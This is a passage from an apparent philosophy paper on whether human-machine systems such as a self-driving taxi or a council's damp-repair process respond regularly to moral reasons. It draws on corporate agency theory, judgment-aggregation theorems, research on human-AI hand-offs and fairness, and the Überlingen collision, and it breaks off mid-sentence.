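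Björnsson and Hess give the example of Acme, an invented manufacturer of industrial chemicals. Acme is committed to certain views, such as that new products are a good way to raise profits, and to certain goals, such as making money and being environmentally responsible. When the board considers a line of steel additives, its members can work out what follows from these commitments regardless of their own opinions, much as a barrister can work out what her client's instructions require. The decision then guides employees who disagree with it or have never thought about it. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the commitments are Acme's own. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, agrees that a group's attitudes need not match those of its members, and mentions a board that adopts a judgment none of its members shares.

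Acme can take account of moral reasons in the same way. It may be committed to treating its suppliers and employees with proper regard, and it can rely on members, committees or consultants to find out whether it does. Hess even allows that a company can discover something without any member noticing the discovery. For example, records of environmental damage accumulate, different people respond to different costs, and over time the company develops better habits. According to Hess, earlier accounts of group agents cannot accommodate decisions distributed in this way.

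In the taxi case, one would argue that the company appreciates the reason to stop because its commitment to children's safety leads it to hire testers, write the braking rule and buy better cameras. No individual has to appreciate the reason on each occasion, just as no individual has to keep the whole of Acme's environmental policy in mind.

But the understanding that Björnsson and Hess attribute to their company, Acme, seems to come from the people in it. McKenna has doubted that actual corporations are sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons to be morally responsible. Björnsson and Hess reply that a corporation can make rich use of human cognition and still think for itself. The philosopher Paul Russell holds that moral emotions make moral considerations stand out, and compares people who lack them to people who feel no fear of danger. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme could give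 more authority to people who are skilled at spotting likely breaches of its moral standards. These are good replies for Acme, because people take part in its decisions, but they do not help the taxi when its model is confident and there is no human cognition to draw on.

A case from Björnsson and Hess weakens this objection. A rival accuses Acme of polluting a river, and after a quick investigation the board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme apologises, reprimands managers and begins evaluating the damage so that it can clean up. Every member might privately think the accusation is false, so a company can act on a moral reason that no member believes in. But Acme still relies on its members to understand how one should respond after causing harm, which they can do even if they doubt that Acme is responsible.

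On a functional account, it should not matter in principle whether people or machines perform a function. Björnsson and Hess ask when machines that learn would become moral agents, but they do not answer. For the taxi, the better question is how much of the function of appreciating reasons its machinery performs. Appreciating a reason normally includes weighing it against other reasons and noticing when it no longer applies. A rule that applies the brakes for every vehicle labelled as a school bus does neither, as the burning bus shows. The company as a whole does both, but usually in meetings rather than while the taxi is driving.

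This difference in speed matters because a company's receptivity over six months cannot substitute for receptivity on the road. Suppose that several taxis drive past stopped buses in the autumn. Parents write letters, an insurer raises its premium, an engineer adjusts the model, and by spring the taxis stop reliably. The company may well have discovered a reason and responded to it, in Hess's sense. But a taxi that reaches a bus in October has a few seconds to respond, and the mechanism that produces its behaviour in those seconds is not the one that responded to the parents' letters.

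List proposes that we treat something as an agent in its own right when we can best explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs and desires that make sense of what it does. List regards passing this test as good evidence of agency, not as its definition. Companies often pass, since an account of what each employee did may be too complicated to give, or may not explain the outcome at all. A single taxi does less well. If it drives past a bus, the most informative explanation may be that its model labelled the bus a delivery van, and describing what the taxi believed would add little.

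In *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm require a corporation to be capable of recognising its authority relations with other moral agents, but not to find reasons unaided. On an account like theirs, it would matter whether the taxi company treats a parent's complaint as a claim it has to answer. This could give us good grounds for holding the company to account afterwards, but it leaves open whether anyone or anything recognised the bus.

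### Response without recognition

Perhaps nothing did. Someone who is unimpressed by functions might argue like this:

1. To recognise a reason, one must grasp why the fact matters, and a reliable response to the fact is not enough.
2. Sensors, classifiers and braking rules respond to facts without grasping why they matter.
3. When the model is confident, nothing else contributes to the taxi's decision.

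It follows that the taxi has no receptivity in those cases, even if it detects every bus and stops perfectly each time, because the argument does not depend on its accuracy. Psychopathy lends some support to the first premise. A clever psychopath might predict very accurately which actions other people will call wrong, and we could still doubt that he grasps the reasons against them.

However, the second premise establishes less than it seems to, because what is true of each part need not be true of the whole. Nothing in a driver's visual system grasps why school buses matter either, yet she still recognises the reason to stop. Björnsson and Hess point out that a person's commitments and actions depend on events inside her that are not her own thoughts or choices, and that this does not undermine her control so long as her commitments and reasoning largely shape how those events affect what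 she does.

One reply is that the driver's visual system passes its results to someone who understands them, while the taxi's classifier passes its label to a rule. This difference seems crucial to me. The argument against the taxi fails if something at the level of the whole taxi, or the whole company, understands the classifier's labels as the driver understands what she sees. Otherwise, the comparison with the visual system doesn't show that the taxi recognises reasons.

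The second premise, though plausible for a camera or a braking rule, is also less secure for a language model. A company could now add one that writes a sensible paragraph on why children near a bus are a reason to stop, and that perhaps handles the burning bus correctly. Anyone who insists that the model only imitates understanding needs a criterion for understanding other than performance.

Consciousness is the obvious candidate. Björnsson and Hess accept that a responsible agent may have to bring information together as consciousness does for us, but they see no role for the purely qualitative side of experience. Fischer and Ravizza are less definite. The philosopher Alfred Mele asked them whether beings with no emotions could be morally responsible if they had desires for the welfare of others and beliefs about what they ought to do. They replied that the answer may depend on whether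 moral responsibility means being a fair target for attitudes such as resentment, or only for judgments of right and wrong. In either case, they would require the beings to see themselves as fair targets.

Denying that the taxi recognises anything would not excuse the people who run it. They deliberated and decided to put it on the road, and we can assess that deliberation in the usual way, as we would if someone settled an important matter by tossing a coin. But we could no longer say that their guidance control extends through the taxi to each stop it makes.

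Someone who takes this view would not say that the taxi recognises reasons, but she can still ask in which cases it would respond correctly to a sufficient reason and whether those cases form an understandable pattern. For brevity, one can still speak of what the system recognises, as long as the argument does not assume that it has a mind.

### What the components must share

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's pattern of recognising reasons to make sense in light of her values and to be minimally grounded in reality. Two people can meet these requirements together. A blind woman, for example, might ask her six-year-old grandson every morning whether the curtains across the road are open. The neighbour there is old and lives alone, but the boy does not know why his grandmother asks. When he tells her at eleven that the curtains are still closed, she rings the neighbour's daughter. Together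 they have recognised a reason that neither could have recognised alone, since the boy supplied the contact with reality and his grandmother supplied the values.

The arrangement breaks down easily. Suppose the neighbour opens her curtains one morning, goes out and falls in her front garden. The boy sees her lying there but reports, truthfully, only that the curtains are open. His grandmother has not told him what she is worried about, so he does not know that the fall matters. For the arrangement to work, the observer must report facts to the person with the concern, and must also be told enough about that concern to know what to look for.

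The taxi's remote worker faces a similar difficulty. Suppose a plain white minibus has stopped with its lights flashing and children are getting out. The model is unsure, so it sends the worker the image and asks whether the vehicle is a school bus. The minibus belongs to a swimming club, so she answers that it is not, and the taxi drives on. She had the right values and the image contained the relevant fact, but she was asked only about the type of vehicle, so she did not apply her values to that fact. A different question, such as whether there was any reason to stop, would have let her do so, provided the picture was wide enough to show the children and her answer could reach the brakes in time.

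A label can also be too coarse to convey how strong a reason is. "School bus" is the same label whether two children are waiting at the kerb or twelve are already in the road. This does no harm if the rule is always to stop, but it matters when the taxi has to weigh one reason against another, for instance because an ambulance is trying to get past. If the planning software receives only the label, it cannot give more weight to the stronger reason, even with better sensors.

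How much information the components must share depends on what the system must decide. Björnsson and Hess suggest that a corporation can achieve something like the integration associated with consciousness if it broadcasts information widely to the systems that govern its actions and priorities. The grandmother and the boy could manage well enough with less, if he knew that she was worried about the neighbour and she sometimes asked him what else he could see.

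### Whether the mechanism stays the same

All of this assumes that the components belong to one mechanism. But the model handles some buses by itself and the worker handles others. If these are two mechanisms, we ought to assess them separately, and what the worker would notice is irrelevant to cases the model decides alone.

Fischer and Ravizza cannot settle this question. They admit that they rely on intuition to tell mechanisms apart, and they invite readers to check whether they do so consistently, which isn't always easy. Mele describes Fred, an agoraphobic who misses his daughter's wedding but would leave his house if there were a raging fire. Fischer and Ravizza hold that Fred's actual mechanism could have responded to the reason to attend the wedding, so he is morally responsible for staying home, though probably not blameworthy. But when Brown, an addict, resists his drug for a strong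 reason, they hold that a different mechanism is operating.

They are firmer about manipulation. They think that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs directly or processes the inputs "through direct electronic manipulation". Taken literally, this would disqualify the taxi, since it processes everything electronically. But in their examples, somebody interferes with a person's mind without her knowledge or consent, and this troubles them more than the electronics. Judith, for example, has always been peaceful until scientists secretly give her a very strong desire to be violent.

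Hess compares a belief that outsiders impose on a company against its own commitments to brainwashing, and treats the belief as external to the company. The nearest equivalent for the taxi would be a supplier that replaces the model overnight without telling the company. If the company tests and approves the new model, there is much less reason to call the replacement manipulation, although the mechanism may still have changed. A new worker at the remote desk need not change the mechanism if she would answer much as the last one did. List notes that we do not intuitively absolve a corporation of an old wrong just because its managers and employees have since left.

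Consider a human driver who glances at most vehicles but slows down and looks again when she is unsure what she has seen. We would say she uses one mechanism for both easy and hard cases, because looking again when unsure is part of how she drives. The rule that sends uncertain images to the worker does something similar, so it seems natural to treat the model, the worker and the rule as parts of one mechanism.

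When we compare cases, we should hold fixed the rule that decides when the worker sees an image, but not whether she sees one. Suppose the rule sends her an image when the model's confidence is below 80 per cent. One clear morning, the model classifies a school bus as a delivery van with 97 per cent confidence, and the taxi drives past. The worker would have recognised the bus immediately, but we should credit the mechanism with her ability only in cases where the rule would send her the image. It did not do so here. If fog had reduced the model's confidence to 60 per cent, she would have received the image and the taxi would have stopped.

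So we should hold the rule fixed and let its results vary with the circumstances. The taxi's receptivity then includes the worker's judgment in exactly the cases the rule would send to her. Hiring a wiser worker does not make the taxi more receptive if she is never consulted. The taxi can therefore recognise a school bus in fog but miss the same bus in sunshine, because the fog makes the model uncertain enough to involve the worker.

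## When component patterns combine into a system pattern

The taxi can drive past a school bus that its remote worker would have recognised. To find out whether a human-machine system is regularly receptive, we therefore need to know how its designers combined its components, as well as what each component would recognise. Some ways of combining orderly components always produce an orderly system, while others can produce one as strange as the ticket buyer who objects to $5 million but not to $6 million.

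In an invented example, a council owns several thousand flats and has to repair those with damp. The cases range in severity from 0, where the damp is just bad enough to justify a repair, to 10, where nobody can safely live in the flat. Every case on the scale therefore gives the council a sufficient reason to act, and higher-numbered cases give stronger reasons.

A component with a threshold of 3 is order-respecting because it misses 0, 1 and 2 and recognises everything from 3 to 10. Order is the part of an understandable pattern that we can check by calculation.

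### Rules that count recognitions

Suppose three components assess every report of damp. A model that examines tenants' photographs has a threshold of 3, a humidity sensor has one of 5, and a housing officer has one of 8. The system's threshold depends on how many of them must recognise a reason before the system does.

| Rule | What the system recognises |
|---|---|
| All three must recognise the reason | 8 to 10 |
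| Any one is enough | 3 to 10 |
| A majority must recognise it | 5 to 10 |

In each case the system has a single threshold, which is the highest, lowest or middle threshold of its components. This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose that a system recognises a reason whenever at least *k* of its *n* components do. Requiring all of them means that *k* = *n*, accepting any one means that *k* = 1, and a majority rule sets *k* at the smallest whole number above *n*/2. If every component respects the order, so does the system:

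1. Suppose the system recognises a reason *r*. Then at least *k* components recognise *r*.
2. Let *s* be a stronger reason of the same kind. Every component that recognises *r* also recognises *s*.
3. So at least *k* components recognise *s*, and the system recognises it too.

The same argument works for any fixed rule under which an extra recognition never changes the system's answer from yes to no. For example, the council could give the officer two votes. But suppose its engineers believe the model and the sensor should never both raise an alarm, so they program the system to treat a double alarm as a fault. With thresholds of 3 and 5, the system would recognise 3 and 4 but ignore everything worse.

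The proof also assumes that the components rank reasons in the same order. A model that responds to how dark a stain looks in a photograph could be perfectly orderly about stains but not about damp, because some of the worst damp is behind the plaster.

Even if the combined pattern is still ordered, the system may not be receptive to reasons. Suppose that one component recognises only dangers to tenants' health and another recognises only dangers to the building. An interviewer could easily understand either one as a specialist. But if the system recognises a reason only when both components do, it will recognise none, and so fail the first clause of Fischer and Ravizza's definition.

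If the components err independently, these rules also preserve order in the tolerant sense, in which a component need only be at least as likely to recognise a stronger reason as a weaker one. We can model each component as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recognising the reason if the number is below its probability of doing so. If the reason becomes stronger and the draws stay the same, none of the probabilities falls, so every component that recognised the weaker reason also recognises the stronger one. The system is therefore at least as likely to recognise the stronger reason.

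### A gap at the hand-off

The council cannot afford to have a person look at every flat, so suppose it divides the cases. The model handles damp below 6 and still has a threshold of 3. A surveyor handles damp of 6 or above. She has spent twenty years in near-derelict buildings and sees sufficient reason for a repair only at 8 or above.

| Strength of the reason | Who decides | Does the system recognise it? |
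|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Model | No |
| 3 to 5 | Model | Yes |
| 6 and 7 | Surveyor | No |
| 8 to 10 | Surveyor | Yes |

A tenant whose damp ranks at 5 gets a repair, while her neighbour, whose damp ranks at 7, does not. The model and the surveyor both respect the order, and an interviewer could easily understand either of them. The inconsistency comes from how the council combined them.

To find out when this happens in general, let *m* be the model's threshold, *p* the person's threshold and *h* the hand-off point. The person handles every reason from *h* up.

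- If *m* is at or above *h*, the model recognises none of the cases it handles. The system recognises only what the person recognises, which is everything from *h* or *p* up, whichever is higher. The order holds.
- If *p* is at or below *h*, the person recognises every case that reaches her. The system recognises everything from *m* or *h* up, whichever is lower. The order holds.
- If *m* < *h* < *p*, the system recognises a reason of strength *m*, which the model handles. It misses the stronger reason *h*, which goes to the person but falls below her threshold. The order breaks.

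So the order breaks exactly when the model's threshold lies below the hand-off point and the person's threshold lies above it. The gap starts at *h* and ends just below *p*. In the council's case, the model's threshold is 3, the hand-off point is 6 and the person's threshold is 8, so the system misses 6 and 7.

Improving a component can create a gap in the reasons the system recognises. If the model had a threshold of 7, the system would recognise only reasons ranked 8, 9 and 10, which is orderly. Retraining the model to recognise reasons from 3 up helps tenants whose damp ranks at 3, 4 or 5 and makes nobody worse off, but the pattern is no longer orderly because the system still misses 6 and 7.

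The council could close the gap by moving the hand-off point up to 8 and letting the model decide 6 and 7. But it presumably hired a surveyor because it did not want a model to decide serious cases. Alternatively, the model could assess every flat, and the council could carry out a repair if either the model or the surveyor recognised a reason. The system would then recognise everything from 3 up, but the surveyor could no longer correct the model when the model mistook a coffee stain for damp.

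A system may need to rank its cases by strength before it can hand over the stronger ones, but the software's ranking of a flat at 7 doesn't necessarily mean that the system has recognised the reason for a repair. Ranking damp is different from treating it as a sufficient reason for a repair, and here only the surveyor does that for flats ranked at 7. In practice, a council would probably use a rough substitute for strength, such as the number of rooms affected. Some bad cases would then stay with the model and some mild ones would go to the surveyor, so the gap would be less clear-cut.

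Many systems, like the taxi, hand over the cases in which the model has least confidence. The system stays orderly if those cases all lie around the model's own threshold. Suppose the council's model has low confidence only on 2, 3 and 4, and the surveyor decides those. The model recognises nothing below this band and everything above it, and the surveyor's judgments within the band are orderly, so the system is orderly whatever her threshold. With a threshold of 8, for example, she rejects all three, and the system recognises everything from 5 up. But if the model has low confidence on 6 and 7 because the photographs are unusual, the surveyor decides those cases and, with the same threshold, misses both, so the gap reappears.

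### What recent work adds about hand-offs

Confidence is useful for deciding when to hand over a case only if it goes with being right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) considers systems that act only when their confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise fall back on a default. Raising the cut-off never makes the remaining decisions less accurate if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is right more often than in the cases above them.

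Doku acknowledges that the theorem is simple. It concerns average accuracy, so it does not guarantee order, but a designer can check for inversion zones before relying on a confidence score. Accuracy should rise with the cut-off, but in one of Doku's tests, on film ratings split by date, a score based on the number of past observations broke this rule as often as random abstention did.

An ideal hand-off would send each case to whichever component was more likely to judge it correctly. When there is a sufficient reason, the system's chance of recognising it would be the larger of the two components' chances. If neither chance falls as reasons get stronger, the larger of the two cannot fall either. So an ideal hand-off would preserve order, at least in the tolerant sense that allows occasional mistakes.

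But a perfect hand-off requires a great deal of knowledge about the person. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study teams in which both the person and the model are calibrated, meaning roughly that their probabilities are right on average within each group of cases they treat alike. They prove that a hand-off rule that is also calibrated minimises the team's errors if and only if it can separate the cases in which the person is more likely than the model to be right from the rest.

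As the person becomes more expert, the hand-off rule may have to make finer distinctions, and it may eventually have to include so much of what she knows that there is no need to consult her. If she uses information that the system cannot observe, the rule generally cannot be perfect. For example, the surveyor may remember a burst pipe in one block years ago, which makes her the better judge of some flats there. If the system has no record of the pipe, the rule can use only her average performance on similar reports.

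Nalisnick and colleagues measure errors of every kind, including unnecessary repairs. A hand-off that minimised total errors could still leave the system's recognition of genuine reasons irregular. Their theorem therefore shows how hard it is to make the best use of a person's knowledge, but not how often real systems have gaps in that recognition.

Sometimes the person decides when to hand a case to the machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), Greenwood, Levy and colleagues model a person who cannot distinguish all the cases she faces. She groups the cases that look the same to her, compares her expected performance on the group with the machine's, and hands over the whole group if the machine would do better on average. A driver may hand over control on a stretch of road without knowing about a hidden driveway there. The machine has its own groups, because it too observes only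 some of the facts.

Whether such groups recognise a reason can depend on something unrelated to its strength. Suppose the surveyor gives the model every report with a photograph and handles the rest herself. The model will recognise damp at 4 if the tenant has sent a photograph, but the surveyor will miss damp at 7 if the tenant has not. Recognition follows an orderly pattern within each set of reports, but not across the two sets combined.

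Greenwood and colleagues also show that the best machine for such a team need not be the one that performs best alone. For instance, if users never let a booking agent book business trips, its designer may do better by training it for personal travel, even if it gets worse at business travel. This makes sense while users keep that habit, but regular receptivity also covers cases that have not arisen, such as a user asking the agent to book a business trip.

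So far the surveyor has had the same threshold no matter which cases she sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They tested three methods by which a model learns which cases to defer to a person. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up about 3 per cent of the training images. With a target of deferring a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare ones.

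Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or non-smooth. People given a set heavily dominated by one class, whether smooth or non-smooth, classified images of that class less accurately than people given a more balanced set. Further analysis suggested that people expect a mixture of answers and begin to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up, much as students do when every answer on a test seems to be B.

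If something similar happens to the surveyor, moving the hand-off point from 6 to 8 might not close the gap. She would then see only serious cases, and the correct answer would always be yes. After many of these she might begin to reject flats at 8, and the system would recognise 7 but miss 8. This is speculative, since the participants were looking at galaxies, and Pesenti and colleagues describe the analysis behind their explanation as exploratory. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a designer can change a hand-off rule without changing the person's judgment.

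A hand-off can also treat similar people differently even when their reasons are equally strong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), by Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, examines systems that show a loan officer the model's prediction only when the prediction is sufficiently certain, so the officer decides some applications with the model's help and others without it. If the model has less data about a minority group, two equally creditworthy applicants may go through different processes because one belongs to that group. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

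Sargeant and colleagues prefer a system that always shows the prediction and adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. The officer then has a prediction for every applicant, which should make it easier for her to apply one standard. But a flag could lead her to demand more evidence from flagged applicants, which would in effect give her two thresholds again. Sargeant and colleagues call the flag legally preferable but say it is uncertain whether it improves decisions in practice.

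### Regular systems with irregular components

Regular components are not necessary for a regular system either. Suppose that the council fits a flat with three detectors, each of which recognises damp from 3 up with one exception. Detector A misses 4, detector B misses 7 and detector C misses 9. Each breaks the order, but a majority of them does not:

| Strength | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
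| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 and 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The system recognises everything from 3 up because at most one detector misses any of these reasons. If the council required all three detectors to agree, the system would miss every reason that any one of them misses. If the council acted on an alarm from any one detector, the system would still cover each detector's gaps, as it does with a majority, but a single false alarm would be enough to send out a builder.

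A majority vote can correct for one mistaken detector but not two. If a contractor replaces C with another unit like B, two of the three detectors miss 7, and the system recognises 6 and 8 but not 7. Adding detectors would not help if most of them had the same fault.

Independence matters just as much when the errors are a matter of chance. Suppose that each detector misses any given reason 10 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least two miss it is

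3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

so the majority misses only 2.8 per cent. But if all three always fail together, the majority misses 10 per cent, and the council has gained nothing by buying two extra detectors.

Shared errors can create a gap that none of the components has. Suppose the detectors err independently at every strength except 7, where the damp tends to reach their shared power supply and make them fail together. Each still recognises 90 per cent of cases at every strength, so each is perfectly regular by itself. But the system recognises 97.2 per cent of cases at 6 and only 90 per cent at 7. An engineer who tested the detectors one at a time could not discover this drop.

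Components are likely to share errors when they learn from the same examples or rely on the same evidence. Three classifiers trained on photographs of wolves in snow may all mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. Adding a person to the vote helps less if she sees only the photograph that misled the classifiers.

Nalisnick and colleagues find a related problem in a method that combines a person's answer with a model's probabilities. The method assumes that, given the true answer, the person's answer and the model's output are independent. Suppose that the model gives an 80 per cent chance that a stain is damp. A caretaker who is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever the true answer is, agrees. The combined probability is

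(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

That is right if she has separate evidence, such as the smell of the room. But if she has only noticed the same dark patch in the same photograph, and the model has already fully accounted for it, her agreement should leave the probability at 80 per cent, because raising it counts the patch twice.

When Nalisnick and colleagues applied this method to nearly 29,000 human classifications of everyday images, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined predictions. They also simulated people helping a model classify skin lesions. The best-calibrated model gave the best combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated model did when the person used only the same image as the model. Their method combines probabilities rather than counting votes, but it fails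 for much the same reason as the council's detectors, because agreement between components means less when they have the same evidence.

### Judgments that depend on one another

So far, each component has been used to answer only one question, whether there is sufficient reason for a repair. But that answer often depends on the answers to other questions. Suppose the council must pay for a repair if and only if the damp is serious and a fault in the building caused it. Three assessors inspect a flat.

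| | Is the damp serious? | Is the building at fault? | Must the council pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | no | no |
| Bruno | no | yes | no |
| Carol | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each assessor is consistent. But if the system decides every question by majority, it accepts that the damp is serious and that the building is at fault, yet denies that the council must pay. It fails to recognise the reason even though it accepts both of the facts that make up that reason.

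*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma and illustrates it with a court whose three judges have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and, therefore, whether he is liable. It also describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of three claims, that the danger is serious, that the device is effective and that the loss of pay is bearable, but each employee rejects one of them, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

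List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem while meeting all of the following conditions. The group must have at least two members, and the propositions to be judged must include two basic ones, *P* and *Q*, as well as "*P* and *Q*" and its negation.

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
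- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the individual judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Judgments are complete if, for each proposition on the list, they include either the proposition or its negation. They are consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include every proposition on the list that follows from them.

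The proof for three people uses the assessors' judgments. Let *P* be "the damp is serious" and *Q* be "the building is at fault". Two of the three accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it, so the group must accept all three propositions or none.

If the group accepts all three, it must also accept "*P* and *Q*", which follows from *P* and *Q*, and so it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", because it has not accepted the negation. But *P* follows from "*P* and *Q*", and the group has not accepted *P*, so this option is impossible too. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd-numbered groups by adding equal numbers of people who accept both *P* and *Q* and people who reject both. For even-numbered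 groups, they choose judgments that give "*P* and *Q*" and its negation equally many supporters, so the group must accept both or neither.

Majority voting caused no trouble when the components had thresholds on a single scale, and another theorem explains why. List (2002) shows in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that a group can avoid the dilemma if its members' judgments are unidimensionally aligned. This means we can line up the members so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments are as coherent as that member's.

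Components with thresholds of 3, 5 and 8 are aligned in this way. If we line them up by threshold, those that recognise any given reason are always at the lower end, and the majority agrees with the component whose threshold is 5. The three assessors cannot be lined up like this. Carol would have to stand at one end, because she alone thinks the council must pay. Asha and Bruno would then both need the one place next to her, Asha because she and Carol agree that the damp is serious, and Bruno because he and Carol agree about the building.

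A group can also avoid inconsistency by giving up systematicity. It can vote only on the premises, here the seriousness of the damp and the fault in the building, and then draw whatever conclusion follows. The assessors would decide that the council must pay. This method always gives a consistent result if the premises are logically independent of each other, though List and Pettit note that it may leave some other propositions undecided.

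They also point out that nothing marks some propositions as the natural premises. One assessor may start from the building's condition and work out whether the council must pay. Another may be more confident that the council should not pay, and conclude that a premise must be false. Deciding by premises can also override a conclusion that everyone shares. The employees would have to give up a pay rise that all three voted to keep.

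The other escapes that List and Pettit discuss are less useful here. The council could let one assessor decide everything, but then there would be little point in having three. It could require unanimity, which keeps the group consistent but leaves many questions open. A committee may be able to leave a repair undecided, but a taxi approaching a school bus will either stop or drive on.

The taxi decides by premises, because its planning software draws the conclusion from what the other components report. Nobody votes on the conclusion, so there is no dilemma. The theorem matters more for a system in which several models and people each answer every question, as a panel would. But when the taxi's engineers divided up the work, they also chose its premises, so the taxi will miss any reason those premises leave out, as it did with the swimming club's minibus.

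Deciding by premises and voting on the conclusion both preserve order. If damp gets worse or the evidence against the building gets stronger, orderly assessors will not withdraw a yes on either premise or on the conclusion. But voting on the conclusion is stricter. Whenever a majority accepts the conclusion, a majority also accepts each premise, but the reverse need not be true. So if the council decides mild cases by premises and severe ones by a vote on the conclusion, the hand-off from the lenient procedure to the strict one may break the order, and the council may reject a severe case even though it would accept a milder one.

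### Fair components and unfair systems

Computer scientists have found the same kind of problem with fairness. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, work mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. More precisely, two people's chances of a favourable outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them, a measure of how different they are for that task.

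They prove that classifiers that are fair for two separate tasks can become unfair when the tasks compete. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and a household-goods advertiser always outbids an employer when both want to reach the same person. Two women are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. The household-goods advertiser bids for one with probability 0.8, because she has just moved house, and for the other with probability 0.2. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task, but the woman who has just moved sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the other sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

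This resembles the council's hand-off. In both cases, something determines which component will deal with a person before anyone considers the reason that matters, and the result depends on which component it is. The woman's new flat is irrelevant to her qualifications, just as the surveyor's workload is to how badly a tenant needs a repair.

Dwork and Ilvento's other main result is that colleges which are each fair can be unfair as a group when students want a place at any one of them. Suppose that two students differ in ability by 0.1, and that each of two colleges would admit the abler one with a probability of 0.3 and the other with a probability of 0.2. Each college is fair. But the students' chances of getting at least one place are 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which differ by 0.15. The system is therefore unfair, although it is orderly, since the abler student still has the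 better chance. The rule that any one recognition is enough preserves the order of cases but can change the distances between them.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest solving the problem of competing advertisements by choosing one of the tasks at random and running only its classifier. The council could similarly toss a coin to decide whether the model or the surveyor handles each report. The system would then recognise damp from 3 to 7 half the time and damp from 8 up every time. Its chance of recognising a reason would never fall as the reason got stronger, so it would respect order in the tolerant sense. But it would miss half the cases at 3, 4 and 5, which it now recognises every time, and a tenant with damp at 7 might object to a coin toss deciding whether it is recognised.

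Dwork and Ilvento also show that designers can build fair systems from components that seem unfair, and they conclude that testing components separately cannot establish whether a system is fair. The same applies to regular receptivity. If the council tested its model and the surveyor separately on flats of every kind, it would find a threshold of 3 for the model and 8 for the surveyor. It would have to send the flats through the hand-off to discover that the system misses 6 and 7.

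## Inconsistent recognition in accidents and measured decisions

Accident investigators can examine how a whole system worked, but only after something has gone wrong. They often have recordings from each component, accurate to the second, so they can work out what each one registered and what the system did as a result.

Their records contain three kinds of inconsistency:

- **Disagreement.** Two components give conflicting answers about one case at the same time. The taxi's model labels a vehicle a delivery van while the remote worker calls it a school bus.
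- **Change over time.** A component changes its answer about one case although nothing relevant in the case has changed. The model labels the vehicle a van, then a bus, then a van again as the taxi approaches.
- **Unlike treatment.** The system responds differently to two cases that give it equally strong reasons. The taxi stops for a bus in one street and drives past an identical bus in the next.

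Treating like cases differently is the only kind of inconsistency that always makes the system's pattern irregular. The council's three damp detectors disagree whenever one of them misses something, but the majority's answers still follow a regular pattern. A component that changes its answer may have got a better view. Whether disagreement or change does harm depends on how the rest of the system responds.

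### Opposed instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes the two planes on crossing paths at the same height, about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

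Each aircraft also carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks the position and height of other aircraft. It first sounds a warning, "traffic, traffic". If the danger persists, it issues a command to climb or descend. The devices on two aircraft coordinate their first commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
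|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS sounds a traffic warning | TCAS sounds a traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb, climb" as the crew begin to descend | TCAS issues "descend, descend", and the crew comply |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew report their descent to Zurich |
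| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the disagreement. Three seconds after the first command, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The pilot in command, an instructor, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot at the controls pulled back on the column, and for a moment the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

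Everyone involved had recognised that the aircraft might collide. What the Tupolev's pilots did not take into account was that the Boeing was descending too, which made their own descent dangerous. Several components had some of the information they needed:

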